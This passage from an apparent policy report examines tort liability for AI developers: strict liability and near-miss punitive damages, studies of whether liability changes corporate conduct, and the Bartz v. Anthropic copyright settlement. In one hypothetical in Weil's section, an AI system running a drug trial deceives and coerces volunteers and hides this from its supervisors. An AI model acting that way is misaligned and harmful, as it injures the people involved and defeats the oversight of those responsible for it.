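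He gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish its model's weights, the numbers that make the model work. If it keeps the weights and lets customers use the model through its own servers, it can log what they do. If it publishes them, anyone can run a copy in private, and the victims of a cyberattack may never prove which model the attacker used. Both rules reward publishing, the riskier choice, because it makes harm harder to trace to the developer, but under negligence a jury may hold that choice against the developer.

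Legislatures could make it more expensive for developers to remain ignorant of risks. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that harm someone after failing to investigate or disclose that kind of harm, or to hire independent evaluators. If the developer with the suspected flaw faced the same $60 million whether it knew about the flaw or had chosen not to check, it would test the model and pay for the repair. After a catastrophe, directors and officers might also have to pay personally if the company had hired no outside evaluators or had skipped a precaution that a comparable developer used. They would be liable even if the company were insolvent, though their personal wealth would also be small compared with the damage.

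### Weil's case for strict liability and near-miss damages

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes after which compensation would not be feasible. Weil therefore proposes that courts make companies pay earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse.

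Weil illustrates the idea with an AI system running a drug trial. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants, who each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. The jury also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, which is divided among the participants, so each receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

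Near-miss damages can correct a failure of deterrence that a multiplier cannot. In the power-grid example, a developer with $3 billion ignores $7 billion of the harm, which comes to $140 million on average at a 2 per cent risk. Suppose its model also has a 20 per cent chance of a minor failure that exposes the same flaw, and the safeguards halve both risks. A punitive award of $700 million after a minor failure would also cost the developer $140 million on average without the safeguards, but $70 million with them. The safeguards would then save the developer that $70 million difference as well as the $30 million they already saved it, so they would be worth $100 million to the developer, the same as their value to the public.

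The scheme depends on near misses being fairly common. In the drug-trial example, an award of $2 billion covers the full risk only if the near miss was certain to happen. If it had a one-in-ten chance, a developer deciding whether to deploy the system would expect to pay only $200 million. An award of $20 billion would raise the expected payment to $2 billion, but many developers could not pay it. Weil concedes that liability works poorly if near misses are rare.

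The safeguards must also reduce both the minor failures and the risk of disaster. If they had no effect on the minor failures, they would again save the $3 billion developer only $30 million. A developer might pay to suppress the minor failures alone, which would remove the warnings without making a disaster less likely. When readers raised this problem in comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, an online summary of the proposal, Weil agreed that it was real. He would allow the extra damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller harm also reduce the larger risk.

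Existing law is a further obstacle because punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, and courts are reluctant to approve punitive awards many times larger than the compensation. In the drug-trial example, the punitive award is 200 times larger. Weil thinks courts could change both rules but that legislatures are more likely to.

Juries would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that did not happen. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on a similar estimate, and that a jury can at least study an actual failure. That is true, but near-miss damages require a more precise estimate than most policies do. A regulator can require a cheap safeguard based on a rough estimate, but a jury that put the chance of catastrophe at 0.02 per cent instead of 0.2 per cent would award $200 million instead of $2 billion.

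### Liability alongside regulation

Van der Merwe and colleagues would probably choose regulation over liability if they had to pick one, because regulation can require precautions before anyone is hurt and doesn't depend on a company's ability to pay. But they would keep liability to support it. Courts can judge new practices case by case while regulators are still writing rules, and an industry would find it harder to win over many courts than one agency. A developer that meets every regulation may still be negligent if it ignores precautions that are standard among its competitors, so liability can encourage more care than regulations require.

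Weil wants the opposite arrangement, with liability at the centre and regulation filling the gaps. He argues that regulators know less than developers about how to make models safe, and that nobody yet has rules that would guarantee the safety of highly capable models. A company that expects to pay for its risks has a reason to look for better safety methods, while a rule can only require known ones. He thinks strict liability gives developers a stronger reason to look than negligence does, because under negligence a developer that follows established practice owes nothing. He would also require developers to carry more liability insurance as their models become more capable, to restrain those that underestimate the danger.

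The argument for relying on companies to look for safer methods themselves is weakest when they benefit from not knowing about a risk, or when they could not pay for the harm from risks they missed. Ramakrishnan has moved towards regulation for related reasons. In September 2024 he wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that detailed government rules might be premature, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. By 2026 he believed they were emerging. He now argues that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and give government officials or independent experts the power to check that work before anyone is harmed.

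## Field evidence from other industries on whether liability changes conduct

Economic models predict that companies take more care when they expect to pay for the harm they cause. This is hard to test because the companies that face the most lawsuits are often in the riskiest businesses, so a simple comparison would make lawsuits look like a cause of accidents. The most useful studies use a sudden change or an odd gap in the law that exposes some people to lawsuits and protects others who are otherwise similar. They come from medicine, manufacturing and chemical pollution, which have a much longer record of litigation than AI.

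Most of these studies use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a court ruling affects only some states, and pollution then rises by 10 per cent in those states and by 4 per cent in the rest. The researcher attributes the gap of 6 percentage points to the ruling, assuming that pollution would otherwise have grown at the same rate in both groups.

### Pollution after parent companies gained protection

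The American Superfund law of 1980 lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) make polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, at an average cost of $43 million each. A subsidiary may not have that much money, and its parent company is not ordinarily responsible for its debts. But some federal appeals courts made parents pay if they controlled, or could have controlled, the subsidiary. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected those tests and held that a parent is liable as an operator only if it ran the polluting facility itself.

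Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in regions where the ruling gave parent companies new protection with plants in regions where courts already applied the narrower test. Their sample covered 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. They compared each plant with others that had the same parent or used the same chemicals. In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection increased their toxic ground pollution by 5 to 9 per cent relative to the others.

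These plants took less care, reducing pollution control in their production processes, such as modifying equipment, by 15 to 17 per cent. Their activity didn't measurably increase in either output or employment. The reduction in care was concentrated in the subsidiaries least able to pay for a clean-up, as the theory of judgment-proof companies predicts, since a parent's protection only matters when its subsidiary runs out of money. It was also concentrated among parents close to financial distress or with existing environmental liabilities. Investors seem to have understood the stakes, because shares in the most exposed parents gained about 1 per cent around the oral arguments.

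This is strong evidence that companies take less care when they can avoid paying part of the cost. The effect is modest, but the ruling removed only one layer of liability, and the subsidiaries still had to pay what they could.

### Hospital safety after caps on damages

Many American states have capped damages for patients' pain and suffering. If the threat of a malpractice suit makes hospitals safer, a cap should make them less safe. Zabinski and Black (2022) tested this in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, using five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005 (Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas, according to the legal review site Jotwell). They counted preventable injuries to hospital patients and found that some types became more common after the caps. Needleman, whose analysis of California's cap UCLA publicised, cited the best available research to put the rise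 associated with caps at 16 per cent.

Most other studies have not found such harm. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence and concluded that caps reduced the use of health care without generally making patients worse off. They note that Zabinski and Black found more non-fatal incidents but no change in deaths after hospital admission. The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members could gain from caps, supported the review with a grant. The null results also call for caution because many of the studies measured deaths, and a hospital can injure more patients without a detectable rise in deaths.

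Other changes in malpractice law suggest that the form of liability matters as well as the amount. Courtemanche and Garuccio describe work by Frakes and Jena, who found that higher malpractice standards reduced injuries to mothers in areas where care had been poor and had no detectable effect where it was already good. One would expect this under negligence, because a higher standard mainly affects those who fall below it.

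Some states also limited joint and several liability, under which a patient can collect the whole award from any one of several defendants. Of the nine results on birth outcomes in the review, six showed an improvement after these limits and none showed harm. This may be because doctors took more care when they could no longer rely on a richer co-defendant to pay their share.

### Military patients who cannot sue

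Caps on damages reduce what a doctor's insurer may have to pay, but they don't remove the threat of a suit. The US military comes closer to removing it, because active-duty personnel cannot sue for malpractice when military doctors treat them on a base. Their families can sue, and so can active-duty patients treated at civilian hospitals under contract with the military.

Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used this gap to compare active-duty patients on and off base. They made the same comparison among patients who could always sue, to account for other differences between the hospitals. They also studied patients who had been unable to sue but moved to places where they could when base hospitals closed. The records covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013, according to NBER's summary of the research, *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018).

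Both methods gave similar results. Hospital patients who could not sue received about 5 per cent less care, measured by spending, and 22 per cent less diagnostic testing, although Frakes and Gruber call their evidence on spending "suggestive". They found no measurable harm to these patients on outcomes including deaths and readmissions. Liability clearly seems to have changed what doctors did, but the extra tests brought no visible benefit. A patient's lawyer can easily point to a missed test afterwards, so a doctor who fears a suit has a reason to order tests even if they are unlikely to help.

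The result may not carry over to other hospitals. Military doctors are more likely to be on a salary, so they have less to gain from extra procedures. Active-duty patients are also healthier than the public, so additional care is less able to improve their survival.

Evidence on drivers is no clearer. According to Jotwell, nearly a dozen studies have tested whether liability makes people drive more safely, with mixed results. The threat of a lawsuit may add little because drivers already have a strong reason to avoid crashes and insurance pays most of the resulting bills.

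### Lawsuits and new products

Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that large American firms that spent more on liability insurance in the 1980s also did more research and development for their size, according to a summary in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019). This result runs against the common objection from companies that liability discourages useful inventions. The business scholar Michael Porter made a similar objection in 1990, when he called American product liability "so extreme and uncertain as to retard innovation". The firms may have done more research because they responded to liability by designing safer products. But the data compared different firms at one period, and firms that invent more may attract more suits.

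A later comparison supports the first explanation. Galasso and Luo (2017) found that medical device patents declined significantly in states that reduced doctors' liability, relative to other states. Doctors who worry less about being sued have less reason to buy devices that prevent injuries, so manufacturers have less reason to invent them.

The 2019 study examined when liability suppresses innovation and found that it did so in medical implants. In the late 1980s, serious problems emerged with jaw implants from Vitek, which filed for bankruptcy in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, a far wealthier chemical company that had supplied Vitek with a polymer. Silicone suppliers faced similar suits over breast implants. Over the next few years, more and more suppliers stopped selling materials to makers of any kind of implant.

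Galasso and Luo compared implant patents with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36 per cent relative to the others. Patenting by American firms fell even relative to foreign firms, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere. Lower demand from patients after the scandals would not explain this difference, because it would have hurt foreign firms too. The suppliers' own research on polymers did not decline, because implants were a small part of their business.

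The suppliers' choice makes sense given what they earned and what they risked. Suppose a supplier makes $1 million a year from selling polymer for implants and expects lawsuits over the implants to cost it $5 million a year. It will stop selling even if patients would gain $100 million from the implants. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that took no part in designing or making an implant, and patenting recovered gradually four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, though their estimate doesn't subtract any benefit from fewer faulty implants.

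Suits against the manufacturer had a milder effect. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device firms from 1995 to 2020. Major groups of suits lasted about seven years on average. While one was active, defendants were about 40 per cent less likely to seek approval for a new product in the category at issue. Their competitors in that category also slowed down, but by less. Neither group slowed down in neighbouring categories, firms kept patenting at the same rate, and they resumed introducing new products soon after the litigation ended. The devices that firms introduced during and after the suits were safer than earlier ones.

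The law of evidence may explain some of the delay. Some state courts may treat a redesign made during a suit as evidence that the original product was defective, so lawyers advise defendants to think carefully before making one. This caution may postpone improvements that the litigation eventually brings about.

The 2024 study also found that deterrence depends on what outsiders can see. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually publishes reports of harm from medical devices in a searchable database. From 1999 to 2019, it kept some reports on 100 product categories in a separate, undisclosed system. Galasso and Luo used this difference in disclosure to show that public information on harm strongly affects the likelihood of a lawsuit.

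### DuPont's decision to keep emitting C8

DuPont had much more control over what the public knew about Teflon, another of its products. From 1951 to 2013 it made Teflon in West Virginia with PFOA, a chemical its staff called C8. Lawsuits later uncovered thousands of internal documents, and Shapira and Zingales (2026) used them in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* to reconstruct a decision the company made in May 1984.

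By then, DuPont had known for two decades that C8 enlarged the livers of laboratory animals. It also knew that the chemical does not break down in the environment and builds up in human blood. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, reported eye defects in the fetuses of exposed rats. DuPont checked the babies of seven women who had worked with C8 while pregnant, and two of the babies had eye and nostril defects. The company moved women out of the unit but did not tell the authorities or the plant's neighbours. In 1984 employees quietly tested local tap water and found C8 in it.

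The heads of DuPont's business units then met to consider three options. They could stop using C8, which the medical and legal departments favoured, but the executives feared this would endanger profits of $100 million to $200 million a year. They could keep using it and burn the waste in an incinerator, which would cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. Or they could carry on as before. They chose to carry on, and more than doubled production.

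Shapira and Zingales convert all later costs and payments into their value in 1984. The incinerator would have cost $18.8 million, and the pollution did at least $369 million of harm, so the incinerator would clearly have been worth its cost to society. The harm estimate counts only the treatment costs and deaths from six diseases among 70,000 people who lived nearby.

DuPont eventually paid more than $1.1 billion. In 2005 it settled a class action for about $107 million, agreed to fund a health study and medical monitoring worth about $350 million, and paid $16.5 million to settle with the EPA. In 2017 it paid $670 million to end about 3,500 individual suits. At the 1984 interest rate of 9.8 per cent, however, all these payments together were worth only about $100 million to someone deciding in 1984. The last one was the largest, but it came 33 years later and accounts for only about $31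 million of that total. (Shapira and Zingales also equate $1 billion paid in 2017 with $100 million in 1984, but at their rate it would be about $46 million.)

If DuPont had been certain to pay, the $18.8 million incinerator would have prevented $100 million in payments, saving the company about $81 million. But if the chance of being caught was below about 19 per cent, polluting was cheaper, even for managers who correctly foresaw everything DuPont would pay if caught. Larger awards would have lowered that threshold, but only to about 5 per cent if the payments had been worth the full $369 million in 1984.

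Nobody knows what probability the executives had in mind. Documents from the 1980s call C8 the company's "number one legal issue", so they did expect a large bill if the facts came out. Shapira and Zingales think they would have put the chance below 19 per cent, because DuPont was caught through a series of unlikely events:

- The neighbours found a lawyer, Robert Bilott, who usually defended chemical companies and knew what to look for in their files.
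- DuPont's own lawyer had written candid emails about C8 without realising that opponents could later search them.
- West Virginia's highest court had just begun to let people sue for the cost of medical monitoring before they became ill.
- Bilott's team spent settlement money on a study of about 65,000 residents, which linked C8 to disease and made the later claims much stronger.

If each of these events had an even chance and they were independent, all of them would happen only about 6 per cent of the time. But this probably understates DuPont's risk, because a journalist or another injured family might have exposed the company by a different route, and some of these events mainly raised the amount it paid. There is also evidence of doubt about the danger, since a memo from the 1984 meeting records a consensus that low, long-term exposure to C8 was not a health hazard. The calculation is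 therefore better evidence that pollution could be profitable than that anyone at DuPont worked this out.

The company also made detection less likely. Its lawyer ran workshops on how to avoid leaving a written record about C8. When DuPont's scientists asked in 1991 for money to study the chemical's effects, executives refused and decided to "do the study after we are sued". Ramakrishnan fears that AI developers have the same incentive to stay ignorant. Shapira and Zingales warn that higher damages alone could make the problem worse, because a company would gain even more by hiding what it knows.

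Regulators and reputation didn't make up for weak liability. A 1976 law presumed that chemicals already in use were safe and relied on companies to report dangers. By the time the dangers became public, the managers of the 1980s had died, retired or otherwise escaped mention in the press.

### The day-care fine

DuPont's case suggests that a payment can be too small, too late or too unlikely to deter, and a well-known experiment suggests that a small payment can even increase the behaviour it penalises. *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, describes a 20-week study of ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where teachers had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, or about $3, for parents who were more than ten minutes late. Late arrivals rose to roughly twice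 their earlier level and stayed high even after the centres dropped the fine in the seventeenth week. The other four centres, which had no fine, saw no such change.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. Parents may have felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting until the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. Or they may not have known how a centre would respond to frequent lateness, and the small fine showed them that the consequences were mild.

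The first explanation is a weak basis for expecting companies to treat settlements as permission to continue, although people often cite the experiment for this. Unlike parents, who have to face the teacher, a company's managers rarely meet the people its products injure, and they already have to weigh costs for shareholders. When the Superfund ruling reduced what parent companies could expect to pay, their subsidiaries polluted more, which is consistent with the expected payments having restrained them. The fine in the experiment was also small compared with the monthly fee, and the experiment did not test whether a large fine would have reduced lateness.

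The second explanation applies more readily to companies. Companies that do not know how courts will treat a new kind of harm may be cautious at first. If the first few cases settle cheaply, other companies may conclude the risk is smaller than they had feared.

### Which conditions frontier developers meet

The table sorts the stronger findings by what liability did and the conditions under which it did so.

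| Effect of liability | Conditions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| More care | The company controls the risk, can afford to pay, and has precautions available | Superfund plants, redesigned medical devices |
| Less useful activity | The company earns little from a use that could bring large claims, or is in the middle of a major suit | Implant suppliers, device firms during litigation |
| More precautions without a measurable gain in safety | A visible precaution helps the defendant in court whether or not it helps anyone else | Diagnostic tests |
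| Little or no deterrence | Harm takes decades to surface, and the company holds most of the evidence | DuPont |

Injuries to a chatbot's own users are the cases where frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, best meet the conditions for liability to increase care. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can change it for everyone at once, and the largest companies can afford an award to one family. The delay between injury and lawsuit is also short compared with DuPont's. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI within five months of his death, with his ChatGPT conversations as evidence.

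A catastrophe that harms outsiders is more like the pollution cases, because the developer may be unable to pay and the victims may not know whom to sue. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that market pressure supports liability when a product injures its buyers, but does much less to discipline companies over catastrophic harm to outsiders. Trout adds that each developer has too little reason to pay for safety research that its rivals can use. Trout, who proposes an insurance mandate, works for a company that insures AI risks and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the Superfund and DuPont evidence points the same way.

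The implant cases apply more closely to developers that sell access to their models. A small company might build a medical service on a frontier model, injure patients and go bankrupt, leaving the patients to sue the developer. If medical customers bring in little of the developer's revenue, it may stop serving them. Galasso and Luo name AI and robotics as fields where this could happen. The exemption Congress gave implant suppliers would be a poor fit, though, if the model's own behaviour caused the injury. DuPont sold a raw material and had no part in designing the jaw implant, whereas a developer decides how its model responds to a patient's question.

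Developers might also respond as the military's doctors did, with precautions that look good in court. If a model adds a warning to every answer, its developer can point to the warnings in front of a jury, but users may be no safer. Testing whether a lawsuit led to more care would require measuring injuries or dangerous replies before and after it, and comparing them with those of a developer that faced no suit. Developers mostly keep the necessary records private. The FDA's undisclosed reports suggest that publishing such records would also change how often people sue, and therefore how much legal risk developers face for causing harm.

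## The Anthropic book settlement and other copyright cases

*Bartz v. Anthropic* ended in the largest known settlement of an American copyright case. The case is easier to study than most settled cases because a judge ruled on much of Anthropic's conduct before the settlement, and the agreement is public.

### What Anthropic did before the suit

Anthropic began collecting books within weeks of its founding in January 2021. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), a co-founder first downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. In June 2021 he copied at least five million more from another pirate library, Library Genesis (LibGen), and in July 2022 the company took at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). Judge William Alsup wrote that Anthropic could have bought books but preferred to steal them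 to avoid what its chief executive called a "legal/practice/business slog".

The company later became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons", though it kept the files. In February 2024 it hired the former head of partnerships at Google's book-scanning project. He asked major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse. His team instead spent many millions of dollars on millions of printed books, often second-hand, and contractors cut off the bindings and scanned the pages.

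### From the suit to final approval

Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in August 2024. In June 2025 Judge Alsup ruled that training models on their books was fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent, because the training was "exceedingly transformative". He ruled that scanning purchased books was also fair use, since the company had only replaced paper copies with digital ones. But fair use did not cover building a permanent library from pirated copies, so that claim could go to trial.

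Sookman (2025) points out in *Anthropic AI decision on copyright fair use* that Alsup did not decide whether downloading pirated books solely for training could be fair use. Alsup also did not rule on the model's output, because the plaintiffs had not alleged that Claude reproduced their books for its users.

In July 2025 Alsup let the case proceed as a class action. His *Order on Class Certification* (2025) covers owners of books that Anthropic took from LibGen and PiLiMi, if the books had a standard identifying number and a timely American copyright registration. It leaves out Books3 and the scanned books. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Seeks Appeal of Authors' Class in AI Training Dispute* (2025) reported that Anthropic asked an appeals court to step in, arguing that the decision put "inordinate pressure" on it to settle regardless of the merits.

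The two sides agreed on the main terms on 25 August, 39 days after certification and before the appeals court acted. Alsup gave preliminary approval in September and later retired. His successor on the case, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, signed the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) on 20 July 2026. By then owners had claimed 440,490 of the 482,460 books (91.3 per cent) on the agreed list. PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2026) reported in October that the lawyers expected the first payments to go out in the week of 23 November.

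### What $1.5 billion amounts to

The $1.5 billion settlement comes to about $3,110 for each of the 482,460 books. After legal fees of about $101 million and the roughly $21 million in other costs that the authors' lawyers requested, about $1.38 billion would remain, or $3,130 before interest for each book that someone claimed. Authors often have to share the payment for a book with their publishers.

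American copyright law lets owners claim statutory damages without proving what they lost. A court sets these damages within a fixed range. The court's *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2025) gives the possible amounts per book, and the table shows them multiplied by the number of books.

| Outcome | Per book | All 482,460 books | Settlement as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
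| Minimum if Anthropic reasonably believed its copying was lawful | $200 | $0.1bn | 15.5 times |
| Minimum for ordinary infringement | $750 | $0.36bn | 4.1 times |
| Maximum for wilful infringement | $150,000 | $72.4bn | 0.02 times |

Earlier estimates were higher because nobody had yet removed duplicates and unregistered books from the count. Law360 reported that Anthropic had told the appeals court it might owe hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic used a figure of five million books when opposing certification, which would put the maximum at $750 billion.

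The settlement was about 2 per cent of the $72.4 billion maximum and four times the ordinary minimum, but neither comparison shows whether it was cheap or generous. Anthropic would have owed the maximum only if a jury had found wilful infringement and awarded the top amount for every book, and if neither the judge nor an appeals court had cut the award. But a jury that found wilful infringement could still have awarded far more than the settlement. The payment also does not show how likely Anthropic thought it was to lose, because a small chance of a huge award can carry the same expected liability as a large chance of a modest one.

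Comparisons with the company's value are even less informative. In the week it signed the settlement, Anthropic announced that investors had valued it at $183 billion, so the payment was about 0.8 per cent of its value. When it went public in November 2026, it was valued at about $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. The same payment was then less than 0.1 per cent of its value, only because the company had grown. These ratios show that the payment did not threaten the company's survival, but not whether it was large enough to deter, because that depends on what the company gained from the conduct.

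Part of that gain was the money saved by not buying the books. At a hypothetical $15 each, seven million books would have cost $105 million, plus scanning. The $1.5 billion settlement was about 14 times as much. If a developer expected to pay that amount when caught, and saved only the purchase price, piracy would be worthwhile only if the developer thought the chance of paying was below 7 per cent.

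But piracy also gave Anthropic the books about three years before it started buying them, while it was a new company trying to catch up with larger rivals. If that head start was worth $1 billion, piracy would have been worthwhile as long as the chance of having to pay such a settlement was below about 74 per cent. Nobody has published an estimate of the head start's value, so it is not known whether the settlement took away the gain.

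### Why Anthropic settled when it did

The downloads were three to four years old when Anthropic settled, and its own staff had always known about them. The ruling and the size of the class changed the company's potential losses in the summer of 2025. The pirated books in the original complaint included six titles by the three authors, for which statutory damages could total at most $900,000. Class certification raised the maximum to tens of billions of dollars.

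Once the judge certified the class, outsiders expected a settlement. In July 2025 Publishers Weekly's *Judge Rules Class Action Suit Against Anthropic Can Proceed* (2025) cited experts who thought the company could face a billion-dollar settlement, and a litigator told The Recorder that the potential damages might soon motivate Anthropic to settle. Authors Alliance (2025), a group that supports wide access to books, warned the appeals court that with tens of billions of dollars at stake, certification would keep important legal questions from being properly answered.

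If outsiders could predict the settlement from the size of the class, they learned little more about Anthropic's conduct when it settled. A developer with a good defence might have settled too, since even a 2.1 per cent chance of the maximum award has an expected cost of $1.5 billion. The court's orders, which quote Anthropic's internal messages, are better evidence of what the company did. But they are not a jury's findings, and because Anthropic had asked for summary judgment, Alsup had to resolve factual doubts in the authors' favour.

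Hidden evidence probably mattered less than it does in most early settlements. The lawyers had taken dozens of depositions and exchanged hundreds of thousands of pages, and Alsup thought both sides were "reasonably well informed" when they settled. However, he was due to decide that month which of Anthropic's communications with its lawyers it could keep private, and the settlement made that decision unnecessary. Those messages might have shown whether the company believed the downloads were lawful, which could have moved the award towards either end of the range.

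A similar case against Meta suggests how much the form of a lawsuit can affect its outcome. Authors sued Meta for training its models on their books. Fortune's *Anthropic reaches $1.5 billion settlement with authors in landmark copyright case* (2025) reported that Meta had to disclose emails suggesting it knowingly used LibGen. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), another judge in the same court considered the downloads together with the training they were for, and ruled that both were fair use because the authors had not shown harm to the market for their books. No class had been certified, so the decision applied to only 13 authors. By the end of 2025, Meta had won most of its case, while Anthropic, which had used the same pirate library, had agreed to pay $1.5 billion.

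### What the agreement required and left free

The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) requires Anthropic to destroy the files it took from LibGen and PiLiMi, and any copies made from them, within 30 days of final judgment, except for anything the law requires it to preserve. Anthropic must confirm the destruction in writing to the authors' lawyers. The clause does not mention Books3, and it expressly lets the company keep its scanned books.

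The authors gave up claims over what Anthropic had done with the listed books up to 25 August 2025, including training on them. They kept their claims over later conduct, books not on the list, and anything Anthropic's models produce. The agreement does not license future training, though under Alsup's ruling Anthropic would not need a licence for books it buys.

The company also stated that none of its commercially released models had been trained on any part of the LibGen or PiLiMi collections. News reports often missed this. For example, *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, said the company had used pirated copies to train Claude. The court's fair-use order says that Anthropic trained various models on parts of the pirated collections, but those could include research models it never sold. The company's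 statement is a promise that the court has repeated but not tested.

Anthropic agreed to pay $600 million by final approval and the remaining $900 million within two years of preliminary approval. The later payments would be due sooner if Anthropic raised at least $5 billion from investors or at least $10 billion by going public. This condition reduced the risk that the company would run out of money while it still owed the authors.

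### How each side describes the deal

Anthropic presents the settlement as the end of an old problem. In September 2025 its deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, told Fortune that it would resolve the "remaining legacy claims" after a landmark ruling in the company's favour. When the court gave final approval, Sridhar said the ruling that training on books is fair use "remains the law today", according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026).

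The downloads were old, but Anthropic still had the files when it settled. Sridhar describes the law too confidently. Other judges don't have to follow a trial court's ruling, and the settlement ended the case before an appeals court could review the ruling. The judge in the Meta case ruled for the company but wrote that training on copyrighted books without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances.

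Some authors objected that the settlement was too small, paid the lawyers too much or left out deserving copyright owners. Others wanted a trial, or more control over Anthropic's future conduct, such as requiring it to delete its models, credit sources in its answers, pay for licences or stop training on scanned books. One author complained that Anthropic would escape liability for what it had done without accepting wider limits on what it could do next.

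Martínez-Olguín overruled the objections. She wrote that objections to the amount ignored the risks of a trial, and that the requests for new limits went beyond what this settlement could provide. But she awarded the lawyers less than the $187.5 million in fees they had requested. She counted the high claims rate as a sign of support, but it is weak evidence that authors thought the amount was fair, because those who disliked the deal still had good reason to claim the money.

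The 350 owners who opted out in time gave up a fairly certain payment for a chance at a larger one. Their 1,802 books could bring them from nothing to $270 million in statutory damages. Reuters reported that some had filed their own suits, which were still under way in July 2026.

### Whether developers now get their data differently

The clearest evidence of deterrence comes from before the settlement. Anthropic stopped training on pirated books for legal reasons, and had begun buying printed ones months before the authors sued. Staff said the models took a "performance hit", so the company gave up some quality as well as money. Artists, photographers and authors had already sued other developers in 2023, which would have made the risk more obvious. The prospect of liability seems to have changed how Anthropic obtained books, but the company kept the pirated copies it already had.

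The *Bartz* ruling makes buying and scanning books the obvious choice for other developers. A used copy costs a few dollars and needs no negotiation, whereas a licence requires the owner's consent and usually a much larger payment. Liability may therefore push developers towards lawful copies of books without bringing authors the licence income that many of them want.

Music companies have obtained licences more often. In October 2025, Universal Music settled with Udio, which makes a song generator. Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from October 2025* reports that Udio paid compensation and took licences for Universal's recordings and songs. The two companies also planned a subscription service trained only on licensed music. Warner Music also made a deal with Udio, and legal filings tracked by the law firm McKool Smith show that labels from both groups later dropped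 their claims. Warner also settled with Udio's rival Suno, which agreed to retire its existing models once it had licensed ones.

These deals changed the products more than the *Bartz* settlement did. One likely reason is that a few companies own most commercially valuable recordings, so a developer can license a large catalogue in one negotiation, whereas the 482,460 books in *Bartz* belong to many thousands of authors and publishers. Song generators also compete directly with the music they were trained on, which weakens their fair-use defence and gives the labels more bargaining power.

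News publishers have both sued AI developers and sold them licences. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, then licensed its articles to Amazon in 2025. Copyright Alliance's *AI Copyright Lawsuit Developments in 2025* mentions reports of settlement talks in the combined litigation against OpenAI, which includes the newspaper's suit. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (January 2026) noted that the court was due to consider fair use in that litigation in August 2026. Developers that signed licences before then were paying partly for certainty. They may also have wanted new articles as they appeared, which a scraped archive can't supply, so a licence doesn't prove that the developer feared a lawsuit.

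Court rulings have not pointed in one direction:

- In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (2025), a Delaware federal court rejected a fair-use defence from a company that had used a legal publisher's material to build a competing research tool. The company appealed.
- In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), London's High Court held that an image model was not itself an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it. Getty had dropped its claim about the training, and won only a narrow trademark claim over its watermarks.
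- In *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025), a Munich court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised German song lyrics and could reproduce them.

Film studios are pursuing a different kind of claim against image and video generators. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) lists Disney's suits against Midjourney and MiniMax as the first major AI cases from the large studios. These suits focus on whether the generators produce recognisable characters, so buying a lawful copy of a film for training would not answer the complaint.

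The number of lawsuits has kept rising. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, counted about 30 American cases by the end of 2024 and more than 70 a year later. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from August 2026* (Kim, 2026) reports that music publishers filed most of the new cases in August, and *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) counts eight more in November. The increase does not prove that deterrence has failed, because many suits concern copying from years earlier, and a $1.5 billion settlement encourages other owners to sue even if developers have since changed their methods.

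A proper test would compare what developers downloaded before and after the main rulings, but that information is hard to get. In *Bartz*, Anthropic gave the authors a spreadsheet showing what had gone into its training data, then took it back in April 2025, and the two sides were still arguing over it when Alsup ruled. Licences are easier to count because companies announce them, while a company that still used pirated files would have a strong reason not to disclose it. Some developers may also have responded to the *Bartz* orders by writing fewer candid messages, as DuPont's lawyer taught its staff to do.

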